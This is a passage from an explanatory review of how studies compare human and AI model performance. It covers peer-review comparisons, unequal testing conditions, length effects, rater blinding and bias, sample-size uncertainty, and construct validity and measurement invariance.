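| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

The models were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but more of their correct points mattered. In the last column, only GPT-5.2 has a statistically clear lead over the top-rated humans, with a 95% confidence interval of 3 to 20 points.

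That column gives the share of criticisms that passed, which favours short reviews. The models could make at most five criticisms per paper and averaged 4.2, while the human reviews had no such limit and averaged 8.8. The limit seems more likely to have raised the models' share than lowered it, since a reviewer who must stop at five will leave out the weakest points. Kim and colleagues, however, describe it as stricter on the models. The top-rated humans received 544 passing ratings in total, compared with 259 for GPT-5.2.

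The scientists' verdicts on whole reviews were also less favourable to GPT-5.2 than their rubric scores, which had put it ahead. They judged its review to be at least as good as the top-rated human's in 48.6% of cases, and worse in the rest.

Two features of the design may have helped the models on the rubric. The models were prompted to support each criticism with quotations, which the third test rewards, while the journal reviewers had written for an editor in their own ways. The scientists also can't be regarded as blind to which criticisms came from models, because the models' criticisms had a distinctive layout and the form included a question about which AI reviewers were as good as the human ones.

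Two scientists independently rated 908 of the criticisms. They agreed only 59.9% of the time on significance, which accounted for most of GPT-5.2's advantage. They agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time, but kappa was 0.28, because most criticisms were correct and the raters often disagreed about which ones were not. The averages over 82 papers are more trustworthy than any single rating.

Scoring each criticism separately also doesn't measure what reviewers contribute as a group. Criticisms from two different AI reviewers made the same point about 21% of the time, compared with about 3% for two humans. Together, the three AI reviewers raised only 46% of the points that the human reviewers did, but 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms had no human counterpart, and 82% of those were correct. An editor who replaced three people with three models would lose variety even if every model outscored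 every person. The study didn't follow what happened to the papers, so it doesn't show whose advice would have improved them more.

### Peer review by paid experts

Journal reviewers are usually unpaid and short of time, so King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, took their human baseline from rapidPeer instead. This service, developed at the Harvard institute that King directs, pays outside experts to read a draft before its author submits it to a journal and to write at least a page and a half of constructive advice. The study covers 134 of these reviews, on 124 papers. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of the review they received as high or very high.

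Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper under two conditions: with the human reviewers' instructions and no tools, and with web search and a prompt written for it. The main grader, GPT-5.5, comes from a different company. It chose the better review in each pair overall, then compared the two and scored each from 0 to 10 in up to seven areas, such as methods, framing and sources. The study therefore used both pairwise choice and something close to an analytic rubric. GPT-5.5 judged each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times.

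EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports that the AI review beat the expert review in 132 of 134 pairs, and that in the other two the choice changed with the order of the reviews. Three former journal editors, who did not know who had written each review, also preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments.

The near-unanimous result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a grader from another company can still favour model-written text. King and Worthington tested this by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that the AI reviews kept their advantage, and also kept it among reviews of similar length. Wording and length are therefore unlikely to explain the result. But the rewriting did not change which points the reviews made, so GPT-5.5 could still have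 favoured the kinds of points that models tend to make.

The editors' judgments are better evidence on that question, but there are few of them. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes the 30 judgments as three editors' views of ten pairs, which is far less information than 30 separate pairs would provide. The editors also had not read the papers, so they could tell whether a criticism sounded useful but often not whether it was right. In a later check, GPT-5.5 had the full manuscripts and still chose the AI review in at least 132 pairs.

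Erz (2026) raises other objections in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*. The papers were almost all quantitative, and the editors may not have been experts in the papers' subjects, both of which would limit how far the result extends. Erz also objects that a model generated the dimensions on which it then judged the reviews. King and Worthington describe a less troubling procedure, in which the grader used the paper alone to decide which of the review areas were relevant before it compared the reviews.

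### Which side makes more mistakes?

King and Worthington also checked the claims in the human reviews and in the AI reviews written without tools against the manuscripts. They found that 57 of 1,039 assessments in the AI reviews were incorrect (5.5%), compared with 152 of 956 in the human reviews (15.9%). They found no invented sources in the AI reviews. In the study by Kim and colleagues, by contrast, all three models were wrong more often than the top-rated human.

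Newer models and the choice of human reviewers may each explain part of this difference. Kim and colleagues compared the models with the best of up to three reviewers, while most rapidPeer papers had only one. The two studies also defined errors differently. In the Harvard check, a claim counted as an error only if the manuscript contained evidence against it. Claims that nobody could verify from the manuscript stayed in the total but did not count as errors. Kim and colleagues asked specialists whether the criticism was right.

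A reviewer might demand a control experiment that nobody in the subfield uses. A specialist would reject the criticism, but nothing in the manuscript would contradict it. Weak knowledge of such conventions was one of the three main causes of the models' errors in the study by Kim and colleagues. The others were losing track of material across long files and treating minor issues as serious ones. The Harvard check against the manuscript would catch many of the errors caused by losing track of material, but few of the others. It would also catch the errors people make when they misremember a long paper, which they are prone to do. Models quite possibly misreport papers less often than people do and misjudge them more often.

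### Reviews at two journals

King and Worthington cite two other 2026 studies with opposing results. Rajakumar and colleagues found that human reviewers of 119 articles in *BMJ Open* raised more detailed and more varied points than ChatGPT did. At a cardiology journal, Zancanaro and colleagues had two editors rate reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which came from models. The editors rated reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria.

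The *BMJ Open* result is less of an exception than it seems, because the top-rated humans in the comparison by Kim and colleagues would also have won if it had rewarded the number of good points. Both results are compatible with the other finding, that a larger proportion of a model's points may be worth making.

None of these studies shows that papers got better. King and Worthington say they did not measure whether revisions improved the papers, or what would happen to science if journals relied on AI reviewers. They also did not test whether the reviews help an editor decide what to publish, which is the other purpose of peer review. Turner would leave that decision to an accountable person because it involves judging what a field should read.

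### Why the results differ

The age of the model makes the largest visible difference to the results. The clearest evidence is from GDPval, where the best result rose from 47.6% to 84.9% in about half a year while the kind of task and the human standard stayed the same. A finding that people do better can therefore be out of date by the time it is published. The law professors made their choices in August 2025, but the paper came out nine months later, and its results for newer models relied on a model as the judge.

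But the same model can also do well against people in one study and badly in another. Claude Opus 4.7 matched or beat professionals on 80.3% of GDPval comparisons, yet scored slightly below the PhD participants in LabOPBench, the laboratory test. GPT-4o had a higher average score than early-career cardiologists on simulated emergencies, but scored only 13.7% on GDPval. Each pair of results involves the same model, so the difference must come from the tasks, the people or the scoring. The tasks probably account for much of it. The cardiology cases required short written advice, which suited GPT-4o, while GDPval required finished files and LabOPBench required reading photographs and instrument screens.

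The effect of people's effort is harder to separate from other factors. Effort ranged from three minutes for a law answer to seven hours for a typical GDPval task, and none of the four studies varied it. Low effort can't fully explain the models' success, since they also did well against day-long professional work and well-paid reviewers, but it may still explain much of the margin in the law study. A simple, direct test would be to give a random half of the professors an hour and access to their books and see how far the 75% falls.

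Effort can also differ on the models' side. King and Worthington ran Claude at its highest reasoning setting, while Salinas and colleagues left their models at the default settings that a student would use. On GDPval, a better prompt raised GPT-5's score by 5 points, which would be enough to change the winner of a close comparison.

The same responses can produce opposite results depending on what the criteria reward. In Kim and colleagues' data, GPT-5.2 was ahead on the proportion of criticisms that passed every test, behind on correctness, and far behind on the number of good criticisms. An author who has to answer every point might care most about the proportion that passed, while an editor worried about missing a fatal flaw has more reason to care about the number of good criticisms.

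Finally, "people" can mean the average person, the best one, or whoever happened to take part. GPT-5.2 beat the lowest-rated human reviewers by 24 points on the combined test and the top-rated ones by 12. Among the law professors, the average win rate against the models was about 25%, and the best was 51%. The average is the relevant figure for a student choosing between a model and a randomly assigned professor, but a student who can go to the best professor has little to gain from the model, at least in the quality of a single answer.

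## What besides quality can separate the two sets of scores?

Several features of a study, such as time limits, can create or hide a gap between human and model scores even when the rubric is sound and the raters agree. For example, a law professor who has three minutes to answer a student's question about contract law may score below a model largely because of the time limit. Researchers can prevent most of these problems and correct some afterwards.

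### Unequal conditions

*HumanVQA* measured how much testing conditions affect people's scores, using questions about 960 images. The questions have answer keys, so raters couldn't have affected the results. Participants saw each image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and read the question either before the image or only after it. People tested online got 66.9% right in the hardest combination and 81.0% in the easiest. Thirteen of 20 models beat the people who had just a glimpse, but with the same scores, only six beat those who knew the question and took their time.

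Human scores also depend on the equipment people use to view the images. For V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, the published human accuracy is 98.95%. In *HumanVQA*, people reached at most 60.6% on a sample of its questions, even though they had only two options to choose from. They saw the images at a fixed size, so some details may have been too small to make out.

Models can also gain from extra time. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), AI agents write training tasks for another model. When the time limit for one agent, Kimi K3, rose from 45 to 180 minutes, its score on the same rubrics rose from 0.184 to 0.541. The tasks had to be suitably difficult, which the agent could check only by trying drafts on the other model and adjusting them. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a test on open research problems, found no evidence that longer runs gave better submissions. But the agents that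 ran longest also used different models from the rest, so the result doesn't show what more time would do for any one agent.

A time limit can affect the work even if nobody reaches it. *GPUPhysBench* (2026) gave coding agents half the usual time, the usual time, or one and a half times as much to write physics simulations. The share of Claude Opus's programs that met a speed target rose from 54% to 66% to 76%, although it had never reached the usual limit. GPT's share went from 36% to 42% to 40%. People and models should therefore get the same stated limit as well as enough time.

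People also need a reason to use the time well. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, warns that incentives can substantially change how test-takers perform. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviewed 97 papers on decisions that people make with AI. Of these, 88 gave details of pay, but only 47 mentioned both a base payment and a bonus. A flat fee rewards finishing quickly. A bonus for a high rubric score is better, as long as participants know what a good response should contain.

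Knowing what the rubric rewards can also raise one side's scores. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to interpret laboratory reports. Some criteria required a response to state the relevant medical rule and name its source, usually a Chinese guideline, but the prompts did not ask for sources. The models averaged 0.165 on these criteria and 0.366 on applying the evidence to the patient. Zhao and colleagues point out that a response could reach the right conclusion and still lose the attribution points. A doctor who had seen the rubric, or a model whose developers had tuned its prompt on similar rubrics, would gain those points without being any better at medicine. Researchers can ask both the doctors and the models for sources, or drop these criteria.

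The number of attempts can affect scores as much as the conditions of each attempt. If a model's scores have a standard deviation of 8 points across attempts, the best of three will be about 7 points above its average. A person who tries once has no such advantage. In *GPUPhysBench*, single runs passed 47 to 50 of the 50 tasks, while the best of three passed all 50. The paper picked the best run using hidden tests, which a client would not have.

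*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether an AI agent can build other agents for business tasks, shows how such choices can favor either side. Two people attempted each task, with about four hours and the same simulated client to question. The paper compares each human attempt with the mean of three successful builds by the AI agent, which favors the agent because failed builds are left out. But the paper also finds that the agent trails "the stronger human attempt" on most tasks, and this comparison favors people because it uses the better of their two attempts.

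The people in *AppSci-Bench* could also use Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind the agent they were competing against. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) acknowledges that human scores on the six tasks in RE-Bench may be too high for a similar reason, since people had access to AI tools during their eight hours.

Whether unequal working conditions are a fault depends on the research question. A comparison of ability should give people and models the same materials, tools and number of attempts, and people should work without a model's help. Equal time is harder to define, because in 45 minutes a person may finish one draft while a model finishes dozens. It makes sense to report results at several time limits, or to give people enough time that more would hardly help.

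When the goal is to compare what a client would receive, each side should work as it usually does. A programmer in 2026 would normally have an AI assistant, so the human condition in *AppSci-Bench* suits this comparison well. Cost and turnaround time then belong next to the scores, since a client may accept slightly worse work that arrives in ten minutes. For evaluations of dangerous capabilities, STREAM recommends imitating a likely attacker's conditions where possible.

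### Longer responses meet more criteria

A response's length can raise its score because a longer response has more chances to mention something on the rubric. Zhao and colleagues tested this by asking two models for concise, ordinary or detailed interpretations of the same cases. One model's median response grew from about 500 to 1,900 characters and the other's from about 820 to 2,500. Scores rose by 0.058, on a scale from 0 to 1, for each additional 1,000 characters. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), model graders ranked medical answers 1.31 places higher for each doubling in length, after accounting for which model wrote them.

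Length can also influence human raters. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* found that essay length had a stronger association with human scores than with model scores. Having experts rescore a sample therefore doesn't necessarily remove the advantage of longer responses.

One correction is to estimate what each side would score at the same length. Guha Neogi, Mastorakis and colleagues (2026), in *NOEVERA*, did this in a November 2026 evaluation of an AI system that advises engineers on running language models. For each system they compared, they fitted

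$$\text{score} = a + u_{\text{task}} + b\,\ln(\text{words}) + \text{error}.$$

Here $u_{\text{task}}$ allows for easier and harder tasks, and $b$ describes how the score changes with length. Because of the logarithm, going from 300 to 600 words changes the fitted score as much as going from 600 to 1,200. The adjusted score is the fitted average at 1,240 words, $a + b\ln(1240)$.

Suppose people average 0.60 with 400-word responses, models average 0.70 with 1,240-word responses, and $b$ is 0.05 for both. If people wrote 1,240 words, we would expect their average to rise by 0.05 × ln(1240/400), or about 0.06. The models' lead would then shrink from 0.10 to about 0.04.

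In the NoeVera evaluation, adjusting for response length moved scores by less than 0.01 and changed no rankings. NoeVera led an agent with the same tools by 0.18, so length explains almost none of that lead. Guha Neogi and colleagues also removed six rubric items that rewarded calling a tool rather than using evidence correctly. Such items would be especially unfair to people, who may reach the right decision without the tool. However, the evaluation compared only AI systems, and adjusting for length is harder with human responses.

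If people write 300 to 500 words and models write 1,000 to 1,500, a human score adjusted to 1,240 words is an extrapolation, because no human response is that long. Fitting one regression line to both groups is worse, because the estimated effect of length may include the whole difference in scores between people and models. The slope has to come from comparing longer and shorter responses by the same kind of author.

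A more basic objection to adjusting for length is that longer responses may be better. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, studied model answers to 24 exam questions. Within a question, length and score correlated at 0.6 to 0.7, but comparing writers across questions showed no sign that graders rewarded length itself. An answer that covers more of the required points usually needs more words, so adjusting for length would take away some of the credit for covering them.

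A response can also be longer because it is padded. In *Beyond Recall* (2026), models without background information about a person padded their answers with hedging and loosely related facts. Their longer answers tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.60 between length and score. Once the models had the relevant information, the correlation was near zero. A regression on length treats both cases alike because it doesn't account for the content of the extra words.

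Even the experiment by Zhao and colleagues does not separate length from quality, since a model asked for more detail may add useful content. They also adjusted the scores of all ten models using a slope estimated from two, although one model's slope was nearly twice the other's on one set of cases. The adjustment left the ranking on laboratory reports unchanged but moved a different model into second place on simpler cases. They rightly treat it as a check on the main result. A word limit set in advance, like the law study's target of about 90 words, is better because it makes people and models choose what to leave out.

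### Can raters tell who wrote a response?

Removing names does not guarantee blinding, and OpenAI acknowledges that style could reveal the author in GDPval. How often people recognize AI writing varies from reader to reader. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites experiments in which 4,600 participants identified AI-written personal profiles 50% to 52% of the time, but also a study in which people who used language models daily for writing did very well. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study of 63 university lecturers who recognized 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones.

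Models are much better at this. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models one text at a time, with no other information. Three of the latest models distinguished human from AI prose with 94% to 95% accuracy across 36,427 documents. Claude Fable 5.2 also named the reviewer behind 78% of recent reviews from Nature Portfolio journals, so a model grader may recognize an individual writer as well as a human style. Removing names therefore does little to blind a strong model grader, which matters because model graders often prefer model-written text.

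Asking raters to guess whether a person or a model wrote each response tests whether blinding worked. Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* with 32 one-page research plans, 8 by people and 24 by models. Four human raters correctly identified 79% of the model plans and 72% of the human ones. Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 correctly identified all 32. Reporting both percentages is important because a rater who answered "AI" every time would classify 75% of these plans correctly. The average of the two rates is 50% for that rater, the result expected from guessing, and 75.5% for the human raters.

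Raters should guess whether a human or a model wrote each response only after they finish scoring, so that the question does not make them think about authorship as they score. Liu and colleagues had their human raters guess first. When the researchers had a model score all the plans before guessing, its scores still favored the model-written plans by about a point out of five, as the other model graders' scores did.

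Raters can recognize whether a human or a model wrote a response without favoring either. The human raters correctly identified the source of most plans but gave the human plans an average of 3.52 and the model plans 3.51. Comparing the scores of plans that raters believed were human with those they believed were AI would not establish bias either, because a plan's quality can influence the guess. For example, some raters took unrealistic timelines as a sign of AI, and an unrealistic timeline is also a fault in a research plan.

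If raters can tell human responses from model responses, researchers can try rewriting them all in one style. Liu and colleagues had ChatGPT correct the grammar of the human plans with minimal changes to the content. Raters could still recognize these plans by their citations, specialist slang and details that pointed to a particular institute. A heavier rewrite would remove more clues, but it would also make badly written human plans clearer, and clarity was one of the four qualities on the rubric. It could also introduce errors or remove an important detail.

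Rewriting responses may not hide their source from a model grader. When a model had written or edited the prose but a person had supplied the ideas, Fable 5.2 attributed the ideas to a person 99.3% of the time. The best approach is to use the original responses for the main comparison and score rewritten copies as a check. If the gap between human and model scores changed a lot, that would mean wording affects the scores, and researchers would have to decide whether good wording is part of the task.

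### Labels and expectations

Researchers can measure bias directly by showing different raters the same response with different labels. Any average difference in scores must then come from the labels. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* cites Zhu and colleagues (2025), who found that people rate content labelled as AI-written lower regardless of its quality. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* reports that people in Zhu and colleagues' blind tests could not tell human and AI text apart.

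*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* reports a July 2026 experiment on how people's expectations about a model affect their ratings of it. Each of 162 participants read a description of one of six models, then used that model for three tasks. The description was either accurate or presented the model as stronger or weaker than it was. Before using the model, people who expected a stronger one rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who expected a weaker one. The gap narrowed with use but did not close. The quality of participants' work depended on the model's real capability, and the description had no significant effect on it.

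Changes in people's impressions of the model were almost unrelated to how good their work was and depended much more on whether the model had met expectations. These were general impressions of a tool, and expectations may matter less when raters score a single response on a detailed rubric. But the experiment suggests that what raters have heard about models can raise or lower a human baseline's scores. Where blinding is impossible, researchers can ask raters beforehand whether they expect the humans or the model to do better, and report whether the scores follow those expectations.

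### Many ratings from few people

A study can collect thousands of ratings and still contain little information about people in general. Suppose five people each answer 20 tasks and ten raters score every response, which gives 1,000 ratings. The standard error of the human average is then roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{authors}}}{A} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{tasks}}}{T} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{ATR}},$$

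where $A$, $T$ and $R$ are the numbers of authors, tasks and raters. If the standard deviations are 10 points for authors, 10 for tasks, 5 for raters and 15 for everything else, the standard error is 5.3 points. Treating the 1,000 ratings as independent would give 0.7, nearly eight times too small. The table shows three ways of spending another 1,000 ratings.

| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
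| 5 people, 20 tasks, 10 raters | 5.3 |
| Twice as many raters | 5.1 |
| Twice as many tasks | 5.0 |
| Twice as many people | 4.2 |

Adding more human authors helps most here because five is so few. If the claim about a model concerns only that model, there is no wider group of authors to sample, but its score still varies by task and from run to run.

The research-plan study has only eight human-written plans, each by a different person for a different project. Their average score is 3.52, with a standard deviation of 0.59, so the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 3.0 to 4.0. That interval doesn't include the added uncertainty from having only four raters. One weak plan scored 2.4, and without it the average would be 3.68. The apparent tie between people and models could therefore hide a substantial difference in either direction.

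The usual way to calculate such uncertainty is a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample from the data and recalculates the result. It has to draw whole tasks or authors, because ratings of the same task are related. Lin's 3,456 grades come from only 24 questions, so Lin resampled questions. The graders' intraclass correlation was 0.922, but its 95% interval ran from 0.815 to 0.966. Guha Neogi and colleagues resampled tasks and then runs within each task. A comparison with people should also resample authors and raters, although with five authors the intervals still tend to be too narrow.

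Small samples also limit what a significance test can detect. In one part of the NoeVera evaluation, the main comparison used 36 decisions for each way of storing earlier findings, but the decisions all came from eight investigations. Guha Neogi and colleagues therefore based their test on the eight investigations, for which the smallest possible p-value is 2/2⁸, or about 0.008. Another experiment had four scenarios, so the smallest possible p-value was 0.125 and they reported no test.

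A paired design, in which people and models do the same tasks, measures the gap between their scores more precisely than separate sets of the same size. A hard task lowers both scores, so much of its effect cancels out of the gap. If each side does 20 different tasks, scores have a standard deviation of 10 points across tasks, and there is no other source of error, the standard error of the gap is about 3.2 points. It falls to 1.4 if both sides do the same tasks and their scores have a correlation of 0.8. Using the same raters for both sides also cancels the raters' general severity. Pairing can't make up for having too few human authors.

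### A checklist for reading a study

Readers won't be able to answer every question below from published reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports from three leading developers with the STREAM standard and found that they gave many details inconsistently and that all three omitted a few. A missing detail limits what a reader can conclude, though it doesn't prove that the study was careless.

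- How much time did people have, what tools could they use, and what were they paid for?
- Do the conditions suit the claim, whether it concerns ability or the work a client would receive?
- How many attempts did each side get, and how did the researchers choose among them?
- Did the instructions ask for everything the rubric rewards?
- How long were the human and model responses, and does the gap remain at similar lengths?
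- Could raters identify the authors, and did they guess before or after scoring?
- What did raters know or expect about the authors?
- How many different people, tasks and raters produced the scores, and does the confidence interval account for all three?
- Did people and models do the same tasks, and did the same raters score both?

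## Does the same score mean the same thing for a person and a model?

Suppose a study passes every check on that list, and a doctor and a model both score 80% on a clinical rubric. Their responses earned equal credit under the rubric. Concluding that the two would do equally well with next week's patients requires further assumptions, which may hold for the doctor but fail for the model.

### From a score to a claim

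Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a conclusion drawn from a score. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Samuel Messick (1995) argued that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test, because scores depend on the respondents as well as the questions. Only data can show whether an interpretation that holds for one population holds for another. Messick described two main threats to validity. A test may leave out important parts of the construct, the ability that the score is supposed to reflect, or the scores may partly reflect something else. For example, difficult wording in a chemistry exam lowers the scores of poor readers, and a passage in a reading test raises the scores of people who already know it. A model trained on the passage has the same advantage.

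Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, asks researchers to write out the steps from responses to conclusion and check each one. There are typically four steps: the points must reflect what the response did (scoring), the score must hold for other tasks of the same kind (generalization) and for work outside the test (extrapolation), and the resulting decision must be sensible. Careful raters and enough tasks support the first two. Extrapolation is the step most likely to differ between people and models, and evidence that exam scores predict how doctors practise doesn't show that they predict how models perform in practice. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) describes a way to get such evidence for models by checking whether success on exam questions carries over to decisions based on real clinical notes.

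Some theorists think a test needs more than a good argument to be valid. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) explains Denny Borsboom's view that a test is valid only if a real attribute causes the scores. By that standard, equal scores for a person and a model would mean the same thing only if the same attribute produced both. Kane's approach is more practical here, because a hospital can test a prediction about a model's work without settling whether the model has clinical judgment.

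### Why a few criteria can stand for an ability

A rubric checks a few signs of an ability, and this works for people because their misunderstandings are few and regular. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables. All of that person's haikus will be wrong in the same way, so a question or two exposes the mistake. If models misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, they can answer those questions correctly without understanding the concept.

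Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define and use 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked for a new example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. They also misclassified about 27.5% of examples, though the published failure rate is 55% because it is scaled so that guessing counts as 100%. No people took the test, so the claim that a person who could define these concepts would not make such mistakes rests on the researchers' interpretation of the errors.

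Newer results show that the gap depends on the model and the task. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), a Llama model recognized characters' mental states 99.4% of the time but answered only 27.5% of the questions that required applying that knowledge. On a second benchmark the gaps were under 9 points, and on a third, one model did better at applying than at understanding. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found that models are better at judging whether an item belongs on a list than at writing the list. Letting them reason first closed that gap on tasks where they could follow an explicit rule.

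An invented example shows why this matters for a total score. A rubric's two criteria are citing the right guideline and applying it correctly to the patient. People and models each write 100 responses.

| | Cites and applies | Only cites | Only applies | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 52 | 8 | 8 | 32 |
| Models | 38 | 22 | 22 | 18 |

People and models both average 1.2 points out of 2, and both meet each criterion 60% of the time. But the correlation between the two criteria is 0.67 for people and 0.08 for models. If a response is useful only when it meets both criteria, the same average corresponds to 52 useful responses per 100 from people and 38 per 100 from models.

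If the rubric checked only the citation, because that is easier to grade, both groups would score 60%. When people cite the right guideline, they also apply it correctly 87% of the time. For models the figure is 63%, barely above the 60% of all their responses that apply it correctly. Low scores mislead too, since responses without the right citation still apply the guideline correctly 20% of the time for people and 55% for models.

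Across broad tests, a model that beats other models on one test usually beats them on the rest. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found that one general factor explained 66% of the variation in models' test scores, compared with 40% to 50% in people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that such a factor explained 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. But a model that matches people on one test may not match them on another. If every model scored 30 points higher at defining concepts than at applying them, the two scores would correlate perfectly across models, yet a model that matched students on definitions could be far behind them on applications. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues also point out in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) that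 the general factor may be little more than model size and quantity of training data.

### Testing whether a criterion works the same way for both

A test has measurement invariance if people and models of equal ability have the same chances of each score. In the definition that Sühr and colleagues take from the psychometrician William Meredith, with $X$ for the scores, $\xi$ for the ability and $g$ for the group,

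$$P(X \mid \xi, g) = P(X \mid \xi).$$

Once we know the ability, learning whether a person or a model wrote the response should tell us nothing more about the score. Researchers often test this with a linear model of each criterion:

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i$$

The loading $\lambda_i$ is how strongly criterion $i$ depends on the ability, the intercept $\alpha_i$ is how easy the criterion is, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. Factor analysis estimates the loadings and intercepts separately for each group. We can compare the groups' averages only if the loadings and intercepts are the same in both groups. If the loadings match but models have a higher intercept on "names a source", models score higher on that criterion than people of the same ability.

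Differential item functioning (DIF) is a failure of invariance in a single criterion: two groups of equal overall ability differ in their chance of meeting it. A common test is a logistic regression,

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 R + \beta_2 G + \beta_3 RG,$$

where $p$ is the probability of meeting the criterion, $R$ is the writer's score on all the other criteria, and $G$ is 0 for people and 1 for models. If $\beta_3$ is zero, $\beta_2$ is the models' advantage at any given $R$. A $\beta_2$ of 0.85 means that where people have a 50% chance, models have a 70% chance. If $\beta_3$ is not zero, the advantage grows, shrinks or reverses as ability rises.

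DIF analysis finds criteria that are out of line with the rest of the rubric, so it cannot detect a bias that affects every criterion about equally. If models gain a little on every criterion for an irrelevant reason, such as writing more, $R$ rises as well and no criterion stands out. A flagged criterion may still be fair, because models may be better at that part of the job.

The test also needs a lot of data. Even with perfect matching on ability, it takes about 150 human and 150 model responses to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between pass rates of 60% and 75%, and about 350 of each for a difference between 60% and 70%. Correcting for testing 20 criteria raises the 150 to about 285.

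Those numbers assume independent responses, but repeated runs of a few models aren't independent. Suppose researchers run six models 20 times each, and half the variation in meeting a criterion lies between models. The 120 runs then carry as much information about models in general as 120 / (1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 11, independent ones. Adding more models helps less than one might expect. Sühr and colleagues note that a public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many derived from a few pretrained ones, and nobody has said what population a sample of models should represent. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) tested five models on 791,060 facts and found that their gaps in knowledge also tended to overlap.

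One way around this is to treat tasks as the sample and draw conclusions about only one model, though these won't cover later models. If the criterion "applies the cited guideline" appears in several hundred tasks, researchers can compare that model's scores on it with people's, matching responses by their scores on the rest of the rubric.

### What such tests have found

Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) tested this most directly in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*. They compared 931 students with six chatbots on a 22-question chemistry test, and over 4,800 applicants with the same chatbots on a 40-question university entrance exam. Each chatbot took each test 20 times. All the questions were multiple choice, so no rubric or rater was involved.

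Students averaged 71% on the chemistry test and chatbots 76%, but they did well on very different questions. Chatbots did much better on a question about conservation of mass (98% against 48%) and much worse on one with a partial diagram of a solution (48% against 92%). Logistic regression flagged ten of the 22 chemistry questions and ten of the 40 exam questions. Two chemistry experts thought that the chatbots did well where applying a formal rule avoids a common misconception, and badly where a question relied on diagrams, subtle wording or long calculations. But the experts saw which group each question favoured before explaining why, and they did not compare the flagged questions with the others.

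An older method, Mantel–Haenszel, seemed to contradict the regression, giving the opposite direction for all 20 questions that both methods flagged. But in chemistry, students outscored chatbots on every question it listed as favouring chatbots, so the labels were probably swapped. To check for false alarms, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with random groups of human test-takers, and the regression flagged almost nothing except a few weak chemistry questions. That is reassuring about the method, but the people in those groups were independent of one another and the chatbot runs were not, so the number of real differences is less certain than the check suggests.

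Personality questionnaires show a starker difference between people and models. People who agree with a statement usually disagree with its opposite. *GYROval* (2026) cites correlations between such pairs of scales of −0.69 to −0.82 for people, but +0.61 to +0.81 for language models, because the models tended to agree with both. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) also found substantially different factor loadings for people and models. However, these questionnaires have no right answers, so they are weak evidence about rubrics for skilled work.

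Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop giving human tests to models and develop tests specifically for AI. Such tests would help explain how models differ from one another, but someone choosing between a person and a model still needs a common scale. Strict invariance may also be too demanding, since human tests often fail it too. For example, the values index behind *GYROval* is not invariant across countries. It is more useful to check whether a conclusion holds without the flagged criteria. In the chemistry test, dropping the ten flagged questions widens the chatbots' lead from 5 points to 12. Neither figure is the true one, and reporting only the first would hide how much the lead depends on the choice of questions.

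### Performance and competence

A model can also have an ability that its score doesn't show. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) explained this with a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. For example, infants stare longer at an object that floats without support, so they know something about gravity, but they drop toys as if they didn't because they have poor control of their hands.

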